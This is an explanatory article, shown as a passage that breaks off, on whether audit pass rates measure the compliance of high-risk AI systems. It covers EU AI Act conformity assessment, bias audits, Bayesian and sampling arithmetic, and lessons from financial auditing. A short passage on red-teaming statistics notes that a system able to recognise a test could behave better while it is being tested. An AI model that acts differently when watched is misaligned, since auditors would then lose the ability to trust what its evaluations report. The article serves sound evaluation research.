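# Whether audit pass rates measure the compliance of high-risk AI systems

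## What an audit pass is and where AI systems are audited

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone other than the maker examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and writes a conclusion. Financial auditors have long worked this way, and in the 2020s lawmakers in the European Union and New York City began to require something similar for AI. A pass is any favourable conclusion, such as a certificate, a "positive opinion" or a finding that the system conforms to a standard. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of audits counted.

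Audits can be confused with conformity assessments and certification. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker shows, before selling a product in the EU, that the product meets the legal requirements. In some cases the maker does the assessment alone, and it is an audit only when an outside body does it. Certification is narrower and means that an outside body issues a certificate stating that a product or an organisation meets certain requirements.

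Suppose auditors examine 50 hiring tools and pass 45. The pass rate is 90 percent. It covers only the 50 audited tools, and what it shows about them depends on what the auditors were checking for.

An audit pass for software that sorts job applicants' CVs may show that the maker followed a procedure, in which it wrote a risk plan, recorded its tests and put someone in charge. Or it may show that the maker obeys the law, which is a stronger claim because the plan must then deal adequately with the risks and the data must suit the purpose. A reader may also take the pass to show that the software is safe, meaning it does not reject qualified people for bad reasons, whether or not any law covers the case. A maker can keep perfect records on a harmful system, or break the law with a harmless one, for instance because the system keeps no logs.

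*Construct validity* is whether a measure captures what it is named after. A spelling test is a poor measure of writing talent, however carefully the teacher marks it. An audit pass rate called a "compliance rate" has the same weakness if the auditors checked only that certain documents existed. *Criterion validity* is whether a measure agrees with a better, independent measure of the same thing. Doctors check a quick test against a slower, more reliable one, and an audit could similarly be checked against a re-audit, which is a second, deeper examination of the same system. Much of an audit's construct validity can be judged by comparing its criteria with the law, but judging its criterion validity requires data from a second examination, which needs funding.

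### The route under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. It bans some uses and puts its strictest rules for permitted uses on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples. A system is high-risk if its use falls in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs outside assessment under EU product law.

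The maker of an AI system, which the Act calls the provider, first decides whether the system is high-risk. A provider working in a listed area may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk rules. It must document that judgement and register the system, according to the recitals of the 2026 amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Such a system does not undergo a conformity assessment, so no pass rate for high-risk systems would include it.

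Articles 9 to 15 contain the substantive requirements for the remaining systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of the wording is general. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number.

Harmonised standards are meant to fill that gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards organisations write it, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication gives the standard its legal effect, known as the *presumption of conformity*. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a system conforming to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the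 extent that those standards cover those requirements" (quoted from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which marks the 2026 changes). An authority can still show that the system does not meet the requirements.

A system can also be presumed compliant in other ways. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission may, under certain conditions, write "common specifications" that have the same effect. A system trained and tested on data that reflects the setting of its intended use is presumed to comply on that point only, and certain cybersecurity certificates count towards the cybersecurity requirement.

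The presumption links the first reading of a pass to the second, because evidence that a maker followed a standard counts in law as evidence that its system complies. This is a rule about proof, and whether systems built to a standard actually meet the requirement is an empirical question. A badly drafted standard would carry the same presumption as a good one for as long as its reference stands. The presumption covers only the Act's own requirements, not safety in any wider sense.

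The next step is the assessment itself, and who performs it depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems where standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
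| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The maker alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Depends on the product law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A maker that assesses its own system follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules.

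A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority does this instead. A certificate lasts at most four years for systems in the Annex III areas and five for AI in products. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

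Even for regulated products, the law sometimes lets a manufacturer do its own assessment, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments keep that option for products containing high-risk AI systems, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for those systems.

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, then, the Act requires no audit before sale. Under internal control, a maker that finds a fault can repair it and then sign the declaration, and a system may not lawfully go on sale without a signed declaration. The share of lawfully sold systems with a favourable self-assessment will therefore be 100 percent, whatever their quality. Only the notified bodies can produce a pass rate that varies. Under Article 45, they must report certificates and refusals to the national authority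 that supervises them and tell one another about refusals, but the article does not require anyone to publish the number of either.

### Dates, standards and assessors in December 2026

None of these procedures has been mandatory so far. The rules for the Annex III areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Its recitals list several problems, including late standards and the slow creation of national frameworks for conformity assessment.

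According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. For some years, then, many high-risk systems in use may not have gone through any assessment under the Act.

One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is in place. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July as the first standard supporting the Act. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. European Parliament Research's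 *AI Act* reported that the other harmonised standards were still in development in October. The standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The missing standards include those most closely related to how a system behaves. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation in July, and consultation on the drafts on bias and data quality was expected in September. EN 18286 specifies how a company should organise its work, so a maker that conforms to it gains no presumption that its CV-sorting software is accurate or that its training data was suitable.

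The assessors are further behind. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in its response to the Omnibus agreement that designation procedures under the AI Act could start only after further implementing acts at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. If that timing is right, no notified body has been designated under the Act as of December 2026. As a stopgap for products, bodies already notified under the product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If the rules applied today, the lack of standards would require every maker of biometric systems to use a notified body, and none would be available.

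No pass rate therefore exists under the AI Act's high-risk rules, and none can exist for some time. Any audit pass rate quoted for AI in 2026 comes from another scheme, which has different criteria and often covers different things.

### Audits that already produce results

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30/40,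 or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so no result makes a tool fail. An employer can show only that the audit took place and that it published the numbers. Readers who want to pass or fail a tool on its results have to choose their own threshold. Under the EU Act, software of the same kind is high-risk, but its maker will assess it without an outside auditor.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, requires yearly independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform pays the auditor, who decides whether it has met each of its duties under the law and gives an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Platforms have published these reports since late 2024, and the reports are the largest body of graded results bearing on AI in Europe. The audits cover the recommender systems that choose what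 users see, but also the handling of complaints about illegal content, advertising registers and access to data for researchers. Platforms are not "high-risk AI systems" in the AI Act's sense. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to put the recommender systems of very large social media platforms on the high-risk list, but the final Act did not include them. However, where an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or itself qualifies as one, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing it, according to recital 32 of the amending law on EUR-Lex. A DSA opinion may therefore become the first outside check on some AI systems, even though it assesses compliance with a different law.

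Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, also submit to outside assessments, most of them voluntary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that most of this work relies on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues propose stricter audits, in which auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to mark how much confidence an audit can support. For now, a favourable assessment often means that an outside group agreed with a particular claim by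 the company, based on the evidence it could see. Assessments have no common form of conclusion, so a pass rate is hard to define. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models under separate rules, which require developers of the riskiest models to run and document their own evaluations and don't involve a notified body.

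## How much a pass should change the estimate of compliance

An audit pass is like a negative medical test, because the auditor looked for a breach of the law and reported none. A rapid test for an infection misses some infected people and wrongly flags some uninfected ones. If doctors know how often each error occurs and how common the infection is, they can use a standard calculation to find the probability that a person who tests negative is uninfected. The same calculation works for audits, with a breach in place of the infection.

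The *detection rate* of an audit is the share of non-compliant systems that it fails, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of compliant systems that it fails. A regulator or a buyer usually wants a different figure, the *predictive value of a pass*, which is the probability that a system that passed complies. It depends on both rates and on the share of audited systems that comply.

### Bayes' rule for audits

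Suppose auditors examine 1,000 AI systems, of which 700 comply with the law. Compliant systems pass 95 percent of the time, so 665 of them pass. The auditors catch 40 percent of the 300 violators and pass the other 180. In total 845 systems pass, and 665 of those, or 79 percent, comply, up from 70 percent among all 1,000. The rates are illustrative, since no one has yet measured a detection rate for audits under the AI Act.

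A buyer who picked one of the 1,000 systems at random would have a 70 percent chance of getting a compliant one. Choosing only among systems that passed raises the chance to only 79 percent. Suppose better auditors examine the same systems and catch 90 percent of the noncompliant ones.

| | Auditors catch 40% of violators | Auditors catch 90% of violators |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant systems that pass | 665 | 665 |
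| Violators that pass | 180 | 30 |
| Pass rate | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| Share of passed systems that comply | 79% | 96% |

The better audit has the lower pass rate, because all the additional failures are violators. A regulator that ranked auditors by pass rate would put the worse ones first. The lower pass rate is close to the true compliance rate of 70 percent only because the 35 compliant systems that failed nearly offset the 30 violators that passed.

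Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let C be the share of systems that comply, s the share of compliant systems that pass (1 minus the false alarm rate) and d the detection rate. Then:

predictive value of a pass = (C × s) / (C × s + (1 − C) × (1 − d))

The numerator counts compliant systems that pass, and the denominator also includes violators that pass. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* lists the same formula under its medical name, negative predictive value.

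Before the audit, the odds that a system complies are 700 to 300, or about 2.3 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by s / (1 − d), the chance that a compliant system passes divided by the chance that a violator does. The multiplier is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, for the weaker audit and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, for the stronger one. If auditors failed only 5 percent of violators, the same share as of compliant systems, the pass rate would be 95 percent, but the multiplier would be 1 and a pass would give no information about whether a system complies.

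The same ratio applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with made-up rates. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a failure to find anything multiplies the odds of safety by nine. If the rate for safe models is 85 percent instead, the multiplier is only 1.5. Testers who report a single success rate therefore give readers only half of what they need. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and finds that almost no laboratory publishes the success rate from such a trial.

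*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports a low detection rate for an audit that checks whether a language model has already seen the questions in a public benchmark. The auditor compares the model's accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on rewritten versions. Under a rule fixed in advance, the audit flags a planted ten-point advantage only 5 to 11 percent of the time. If 70 percent of models were clean and the rule never flagged a clean one, a model that was not flagged would have at most a 72 percent chance of being clean. The range that the audit reports for the size of the advantage is more useful. For four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the top of that range was about five points or less.

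### From a pass rate back to a compliance rate

Someone reading a published figure has the pass rate and wants the compliance rate, so the calculation has to run in the other direction. The pass rate is the sum of the compliant systems that pass and the violators that pass:

pass rate = C × s + (1 − C) × (1 − d)

Solving for C gives:

C = (pass rate − (1 − d)) / (s − (1 − d))

Epidemiologists call the medical version of this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its properties. With a pass rate of 84.5 percent and a detection rate of 40 percent, the formula gives (0.845 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 70 percent, which is the correct answer. Other detection rates give very different answers for the same pass rate.

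| Detection rate | Compliance rate that fits a pass rate of 84.5% | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 34% |
| 40% | 70% | 79% |
| 60% | 81% | 91% |
| 95% | 88% | 99% |

All four rows assume that compliant systems pass 95 percent of the time. With a detection rate of 15.5 percent, the formula gives a compliance rate of zero, and with perfect detection it gives 89 percent. If the detection rate is unknown, a pass rate of 84.5 percent is therefore compatible with any compliance rate from zero to 89 percent. A detection rate below 15.5 percent gives a negative compliance rate, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues point out that impossible results are useful because they show that the assumed error rates cannot be right for the observed figure.

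A weak audit also makes the estimated compliance rate less precise. The formula divides chance error in the pass rate by s − (1 − d), which is 0.35 when auditors catch 40 percent of violators and 0.90 when they catch 95 percent. For a random sample of 50 systems, the typical chance error in a pass rate near 84.5 percent is about 5 percentage points. This produces an error in the estimated compliance rate of about 15 points for the weaker audit and 6 for the stronger one.

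Those figures assume the detection rate is known. In practice someone has to estimate it, which for audits means doing a re-audit. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant people, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to several times the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the study used to validate the test, which included only 32 people without HIV. A pass rate from hundreds of audits would have the same problem if the auditors' error rates were estimated from a few dozen systems.

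### Why 59 clean tests

An auditor's detection rate depends partly on how much the auditor tests. Suppose an auditor runs CV-sorting software on randomly chosen applications and checks each result. If the software handles 5 percent of applications wrongly, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is 0.95^n, which is 5.1 percent for 58 tests and 4.8 percent for 59. Software that fails at least 5 percent of the time would therefore get through 59 tests without a failure less than one time in twenty. Statisticians say that 59 clean tests show a failure rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

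The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any number of clean tests. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect. The bound u is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had exactly a 5 percent chance:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

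For 59 tests, the bound u is 4.95 percent. For larger samples, it is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a small clean sample that a treatment is harmless. After 10 clean tests, for example, the bound is still 26 percent.

The 95 percent describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular system fails less than 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, that probability also depends on how common bad systems are. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the bound to audit detectors of AI-written text, makes the same distinction and adds that the auditor must fix the number of tests in advance. If an auditor allowed a maker up to ten attempts, each with 59 new cases, unchanged software with a 5 percent failure rate would have a 39 percent chance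 of eventually passing.

Auditors in other fields use the same numbers. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six international accounting firms about how they test a client's internal controls. The firms' stated policies imply samples of 22 to 59 items, and the firms normally plan these samples expecting no failures. A sample of 22 corresponds to a tolerable failure rate of 10 percent at 90 percent confidence. The inspector general's office of the US housing department (HUD OIG, 2011) similarly accepts an exception rate of 5 to 10 percent in its guide for government compliance audits. Even when a sample of this size contains no failures, there may still be several breaches in every hundred cases, and whether that is tolerable depends on what a breach does to the person affected.

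Requiring zero failures can also reject compliant software. Software with a failure rate of 1 percent, well within a 5 percent limit, would fail at least one of 59 tests 45 percent of the time. An auditor can reduce these false alarms by running more tests and allowing a few failures. For computer simulations of nuclear reactors, *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) gives the required number of runs as 93 if one may exceed the limit, 124 if two may and 153 if three may. Each option provides the same protection as 59 runs with none over the limit. With 153 tests and three permitted failures, the software with a 1 percent failure rate would pass 93 percent of the time.

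Detecting rare failures requires far larger samples. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that a clean run, with no harmful answers, puts the rate of such answers below 0.57 percent. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5 percent chance of a clean run, so the test reliably detects failures that common. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 59 percent, and a clean run is close to uninformative.

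These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but test cases built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With ten cases per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard correction that Kaur applies divides the sample size by 1.9, so 59 tests provide about as much evidence as 31 independent ones. The bound also covers only cases like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. If a system can recognise a test and behave better during it, running more tests does not correct the resulting bias.

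### Small groups

A tool can work well overall and fail badly for a small group. Suppose 1 percent of applicants have a foreign degree and the CV-sorting software wrongly rejects every one of them. That adds only one percentage point to the overall failure rate. A random sample of 59 applications has a 55 percent chance of including none from this group, in which case the auditor cannot see the fault.

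The auditor needs 59 tests from the group, with no failures, to conclude that its failure rate is below 5 percent. Only one application in a hundred comes from the group, so a random sample of all applications has to be about a hundred times as large.

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Random tests needed, on average, for a group that is 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
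| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

The figure of 5,900 is only an average, and to be 95 percent sure of finding 59 members of the group, the auditor would have to draw about 7,200 applications. Selecting members of the group directly requires far fewer applications. Drug-safety analysts do this when they apply the rule of three separately to age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. But the auditor must then know in advance which groups matter and have data that identify their members. Only the random sample can help find a fault that affects a group nobody thought to list.

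Comparing two groups is harder than bounding one failure rate. In simulations reported in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method for finding disparities confirmed the same planted gap in about 9 percent of runs when the affected group had 5 members and about 95 percent when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a small group without a confirmed gap as "unresolved" and looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses. On a standard audit form with boxes for pass and fail, such a group would probably count towards a pass.

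In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure for medical risk models on synthetic data with known disparities. They describe three possible reasons for a clean result: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The audit prints the same output in all three cases. A group that looks large enough can still be too small for detecting a disparity in missed diagnoses, because the effective sample is only the group's ill patients. Their procedure for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of features, it found none of 48 planted causes and gave no warning. Because the data were synthetic, these figures do not show how often real audits go wrong.

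### When a larger file passes more easily

Auditors also sample documents, and the size of the document matters. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies "bounded verification", in which a reviewer can check only a fixed number of the claims in a text, and the text passes if every checked claim is true. The paper is about AI-generated summaries in digital libraries, but the same arithmetic applies to a maker's technical documentation.

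In Bańka and Chudziak's main example, half of the texts are entirely true and the other half contain two false claims each. The reviewer checks five claims at random. In a text of 10 claims, the chance of missing both false ones is (5 × 4) / (10 × 9), or 22 percent. In a text of 80 claims, it is (75 × 74) / (80 × 79), or 88 percent. They confirmed the predictions by assembling thousands of texts from claims that earlier researchers had labelled as true or unsupported.

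| | 10 claims, 2 false | 80 claims, 2 false |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable texts that pass | 22% | 88% |
| Pass rate for all texts | 61% | 94% |
| Passed texts that are reliable | 82% | 53% |

The longer texts pass much more often because they have the same number of errors among more true claims, which makes the errors harder to find. A pass on one of them predicts compliance barely better than a coin toss. A maker could exploit this by padding its documentation with accurate but unimportant statements. To keep the predictive value of a pass at 80 percent, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims in a 10-claim text and 40 in an 80-claim text.

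The effect is weaker if the number of errors grows with the length of the text. When a fifth of the claims in an unreliable text were false, whatever its length, the predictive value fell only from 82 to 76 percent. Bańka and Chudziak also assume that the reviewer picks claims at random and never misjudges the ones checked. An auditor who misjudges claims would do worse than the model predicts, but an experienced auditor would do better by going straight to the passages most likely to be wrong.

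They also derive the minimum predictive value that justifies relying on a pass, which is L / (V + L) if accepting a good object brings a benefit V and accepting a bad one brings a loss L. Among the 1,000 systems above, the weaker audit passes 665 compliant systems and 180 violators. Relying on its passes is worthwhile only if accepting a violator does less than 3.7 times as much harm as accepting a compliant system does good. For the stronger audit, which passes 30 violators, the limit is 22 times.

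### What the calculation leaves out

The example holds the number of compliant systems at 700, but companies respond to enforcement. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that is unsure how often its inspector can carry out audits. Under certain conditions, after a long enough run of missed audits, the firm concludes that the inspector lacks capacity and breaks the rules. Better auditing could raise compliance. If a 90 percent detection rate led makers to raise compliance from 70 to 90 percent, the pass rate would be 86.5 percent, slightly above the weaker audit's 84.5 percent. A stricter audit might therefore lower the pass rate at first and raise it later, and a rising pass rate could mean either that makers have improved or that auditors have become more lenient.

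Compliance can also be a matter of degree. A risk plan may omit one minor hazard or all the important ones, and auditors will miss the small omission more often. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* makes the equivalent point about medicine. A test detects disease only above some threshold, so its detection rate is an average over mild and severe cases. Suppose that 100 of the 300 violators are serious and auditors catch 80 percent of them, but only 20 percent of the 200 minor ones. The overall detection rate is still 40 percent. Serious violators make up 10 percent of all systems before the audit and 2.4 percent of those that pass, so a pass is quite good evidence against a serious breach but poor evidence against a minor one.

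A detection rate measured on one set of systems may therefore not hold for another. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test developed in a population where a disease is common will typically detect a smaller share of cases in a population where it is rare. If the serious violators in the example left the market, the auditors' detection rate would fall from 40 to 20 percent even if their audits did not change.

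A harder problem is that experts may disagree about which systems comply. For *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three legal experts from a team of six rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a given article of the AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5 on risk management. Much of the disagreement came from one harsh and one lenient rater, and agreement rose to 0.79 without them. The team included law students, and the raters saw only short excerpts, so trained auditors with full access might agree more often. Harmonised standards, once they exist, should also reduce differences in how experts interpret the Act.

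Until then, the detection rate depends on whose interpretation of the law is used. Suppose a court decides that an "appropriate" level of accuracy is higher than most people had assumed, and 100 of the 700 compliant systems turn out not to comply. The auditors had passed 95 of them. The pass rate is still 84.5 percent, but the share of passed systems that comply drops from 79 to 67 percent, and the auditors' detection rate drops from 40 to 31 percent.

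## How clean opinions and inspection results are read in financial auditing

Nobody has measured how many violators an audit under the AI Act would miss, but researchers have spent decades studying what financial auditors miss. They can compare an auditor's opinion with what came out later, such as a correction to the accounts or a bankruptcy. Financial auditing in the United States produces pass rates at two levels. Accounting firms audit companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, inspects a selection of those audits.

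### What a clean opinion asserts

In a clean opinion, formally called an "unqualified" opinion, the auditor states that a company's financial statements present its position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. An error is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The auditor claims "reasonable assurance", which under the auditing standards means a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor takes no position on whether the company is well run or a good investment.

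At larger listed companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the checks meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts. For example, a company might require a second employee to approve every large payment. If the auditor finds a *material weakness*, meaning a gap in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the controls.

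Auditors can refuse a clean opinion on the accounts too, but US listed companies almost never publish accounts with such a refusal. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), does not normally accept an annual filing if the auditor objects to the accounting. The company has to correct the accounts, persuade the auditor or find another one, so the opinion it finally files will be clean. The pass rate among published opinions is therefore close to 100 percent in good years and bad, as it will be for self-assessments under the AI Act.

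A company near collapse usually still receives a clean opinion, because its accounts can describe its condition accurately. If the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for a year after the date of the accounts, it adds a *going-concern* warning to its report. A pass rate based only on clean opinions would count that company as a pass despite the warning.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

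Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, received clean opinions year after year from Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, erasing nearly $600 million of reported profit. It filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen's staff had shredded audit documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

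Peer review, in which large accounting firms inspected one another, had also failed. A few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte's review of Andersen found its quality control sound. Sarbanes-Oxley then made the PCAOB responsible for inspecting the auditors of listed companies and introduced the auditor's opinion on internal controls.

The share-price evidence on whether investors began to read clean opinions differently is contested. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell by more than market movements would explain in the three days after the firm admitted the shredding. The fall was steeper for clients of the Houston office. Nothing in those companies' accounts had changed, so Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors placed less value on an Andersen opinion. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market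 reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, instead attributed the fall to other news that reached the market at the time.

Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, examined 226 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. They found that auditors who signed after December 2001 were more likely to have given a going-concern warning. A report without a warning may therefore have become better evidence that a company would survive, unless auditors also started warning many more companies that survived.

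### Misses that researchers have measured

Researchers can use restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, to find errors that remained after an audit. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, selected companies whose restated errors could be traced to weak controls and checked whether their internal control reports for the period of the error had disclosed a material weakness. Only about a third of the companies had disclosed one, and the share fell over the years studied. Companies audited by a large firm were less likely to have done so.

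The one-third figure is a detection rate like those used in the calculations above, but it covers only weaknesses that a restatement exposed. The sample omits companies with weak controls that never restated because nobody found the error, and including them would lower the rate. It also omits companies that reported a weakness and repaired it without ever publishing a wrong figure, and including them would raise the rate. The study also tests management and auditor together, since both report on controls.

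Companies may have had reason not to report weaknesses in their controls. In a follow-up, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu compared restating companies that had reported a weakness with those that had not. Shareholder lawsuits and departures of managers and auditors were more common at the companies that had reported one. Reporting a weakness gave plaintiffs evidence that management had known about the problem.

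Audit opinions can also be checked against bankruptcies. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the research on auditors' warnings that a company might fail. In the US studies, roughly 40 to 50 percent of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report. The warnings also predicted failure poorly, since 80 to 90 percent of companies that received one did not fail in the following year.

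Suppose 100 of 10,000 listed companies go bankrupt within a year, auditors warned 55 of those 100, and nine in ten warned companies survive. Auditors therefore issued 550 warnings. Of the 9,450 companies without a warning, 45 go bankrupt, or 0.48 percent, compared with 1 percent of all companies. A company without a warning is thus about half as likely to go bankrupt as the average company. An auditor could cite the 99.5 percent survival rate among companies it did not warn as a sign of accuracy, even though the rate among all companies is 99 percent.

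Auditors reply that they do not forecast bankruptcies. The standard requires them to judge whether there is substantial doubt about a company's survival, and a company can fail because of an event that no one could have foreseen when the auditor signed. A bankruptcy without a warning is therefore not always an audit failure, but an investor who takes the lack of a warning as a sign of safety can still be misled. How often auditors warn companies that later go bankrupt also changes with conditions. Geiger, Raghunandan and Riccardi (2014), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, found that these warnings became more likely once the crisis had begun, much as they had after Enron.

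### Repairs before the signature

The strongest defence of the near-perfect pass rate is that auditors do much of their work before they give an opinion. An auditor who finds that a company has booked next year's sales early asks it to correct the entry. The company does so, the auditor signs, and outsiders see only the clean opinion. On this view, the lack of failures does not show that the audit achieved nothing.

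Direct evidence of what auditors change is scarce because draft accounts are usually confidential. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016) obtained figures for Chinese companies before and after the audit, and reported in *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality* that the auditors' corrections improved the quality of the reported profits. It is hard to know how far this finding applies to other countries, but the study does show auditors changing the numbers before the accounts are published.

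In a hypothetical set of 1,000 draft accounts, 200 contain a material error. Auditors find 120 of the errors, the companies correct them, and all 1,000 companies receive a clean opinion. The share of correct accounts rises from 80 to 92 percent. If the auditors had found only 40 errors, the share would have risen to 84 percent, and all 1,000 companies would still have received a clean opinion.

| | Auditors find 60% of errors | Auditors find 20% of errors |
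|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 800 | 800 |
| Errors corrected before signing | 120 | 40 |
| Errors left in published accounts | 80 | 160 |
| Pass rate | 100% | 100% |
| Passed accounts that are correct | 92% | 84% |

Auditing is valuable in both columns, and the pass rate is the same in both. The argument therefore supports auditing, but not the use of the pass rate to measure it. To tell which column is closer to reality, a reader would need the number and size of the corrections, which companies rarely publish.

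The same would be true of AI audits that allow repairs, because a system that passes after its maker fixes a fault gets the same published result as one that never had the fault.

### PCAOB inspections and the deficiency rate

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. The four largest firms, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Together they audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the US stock market.

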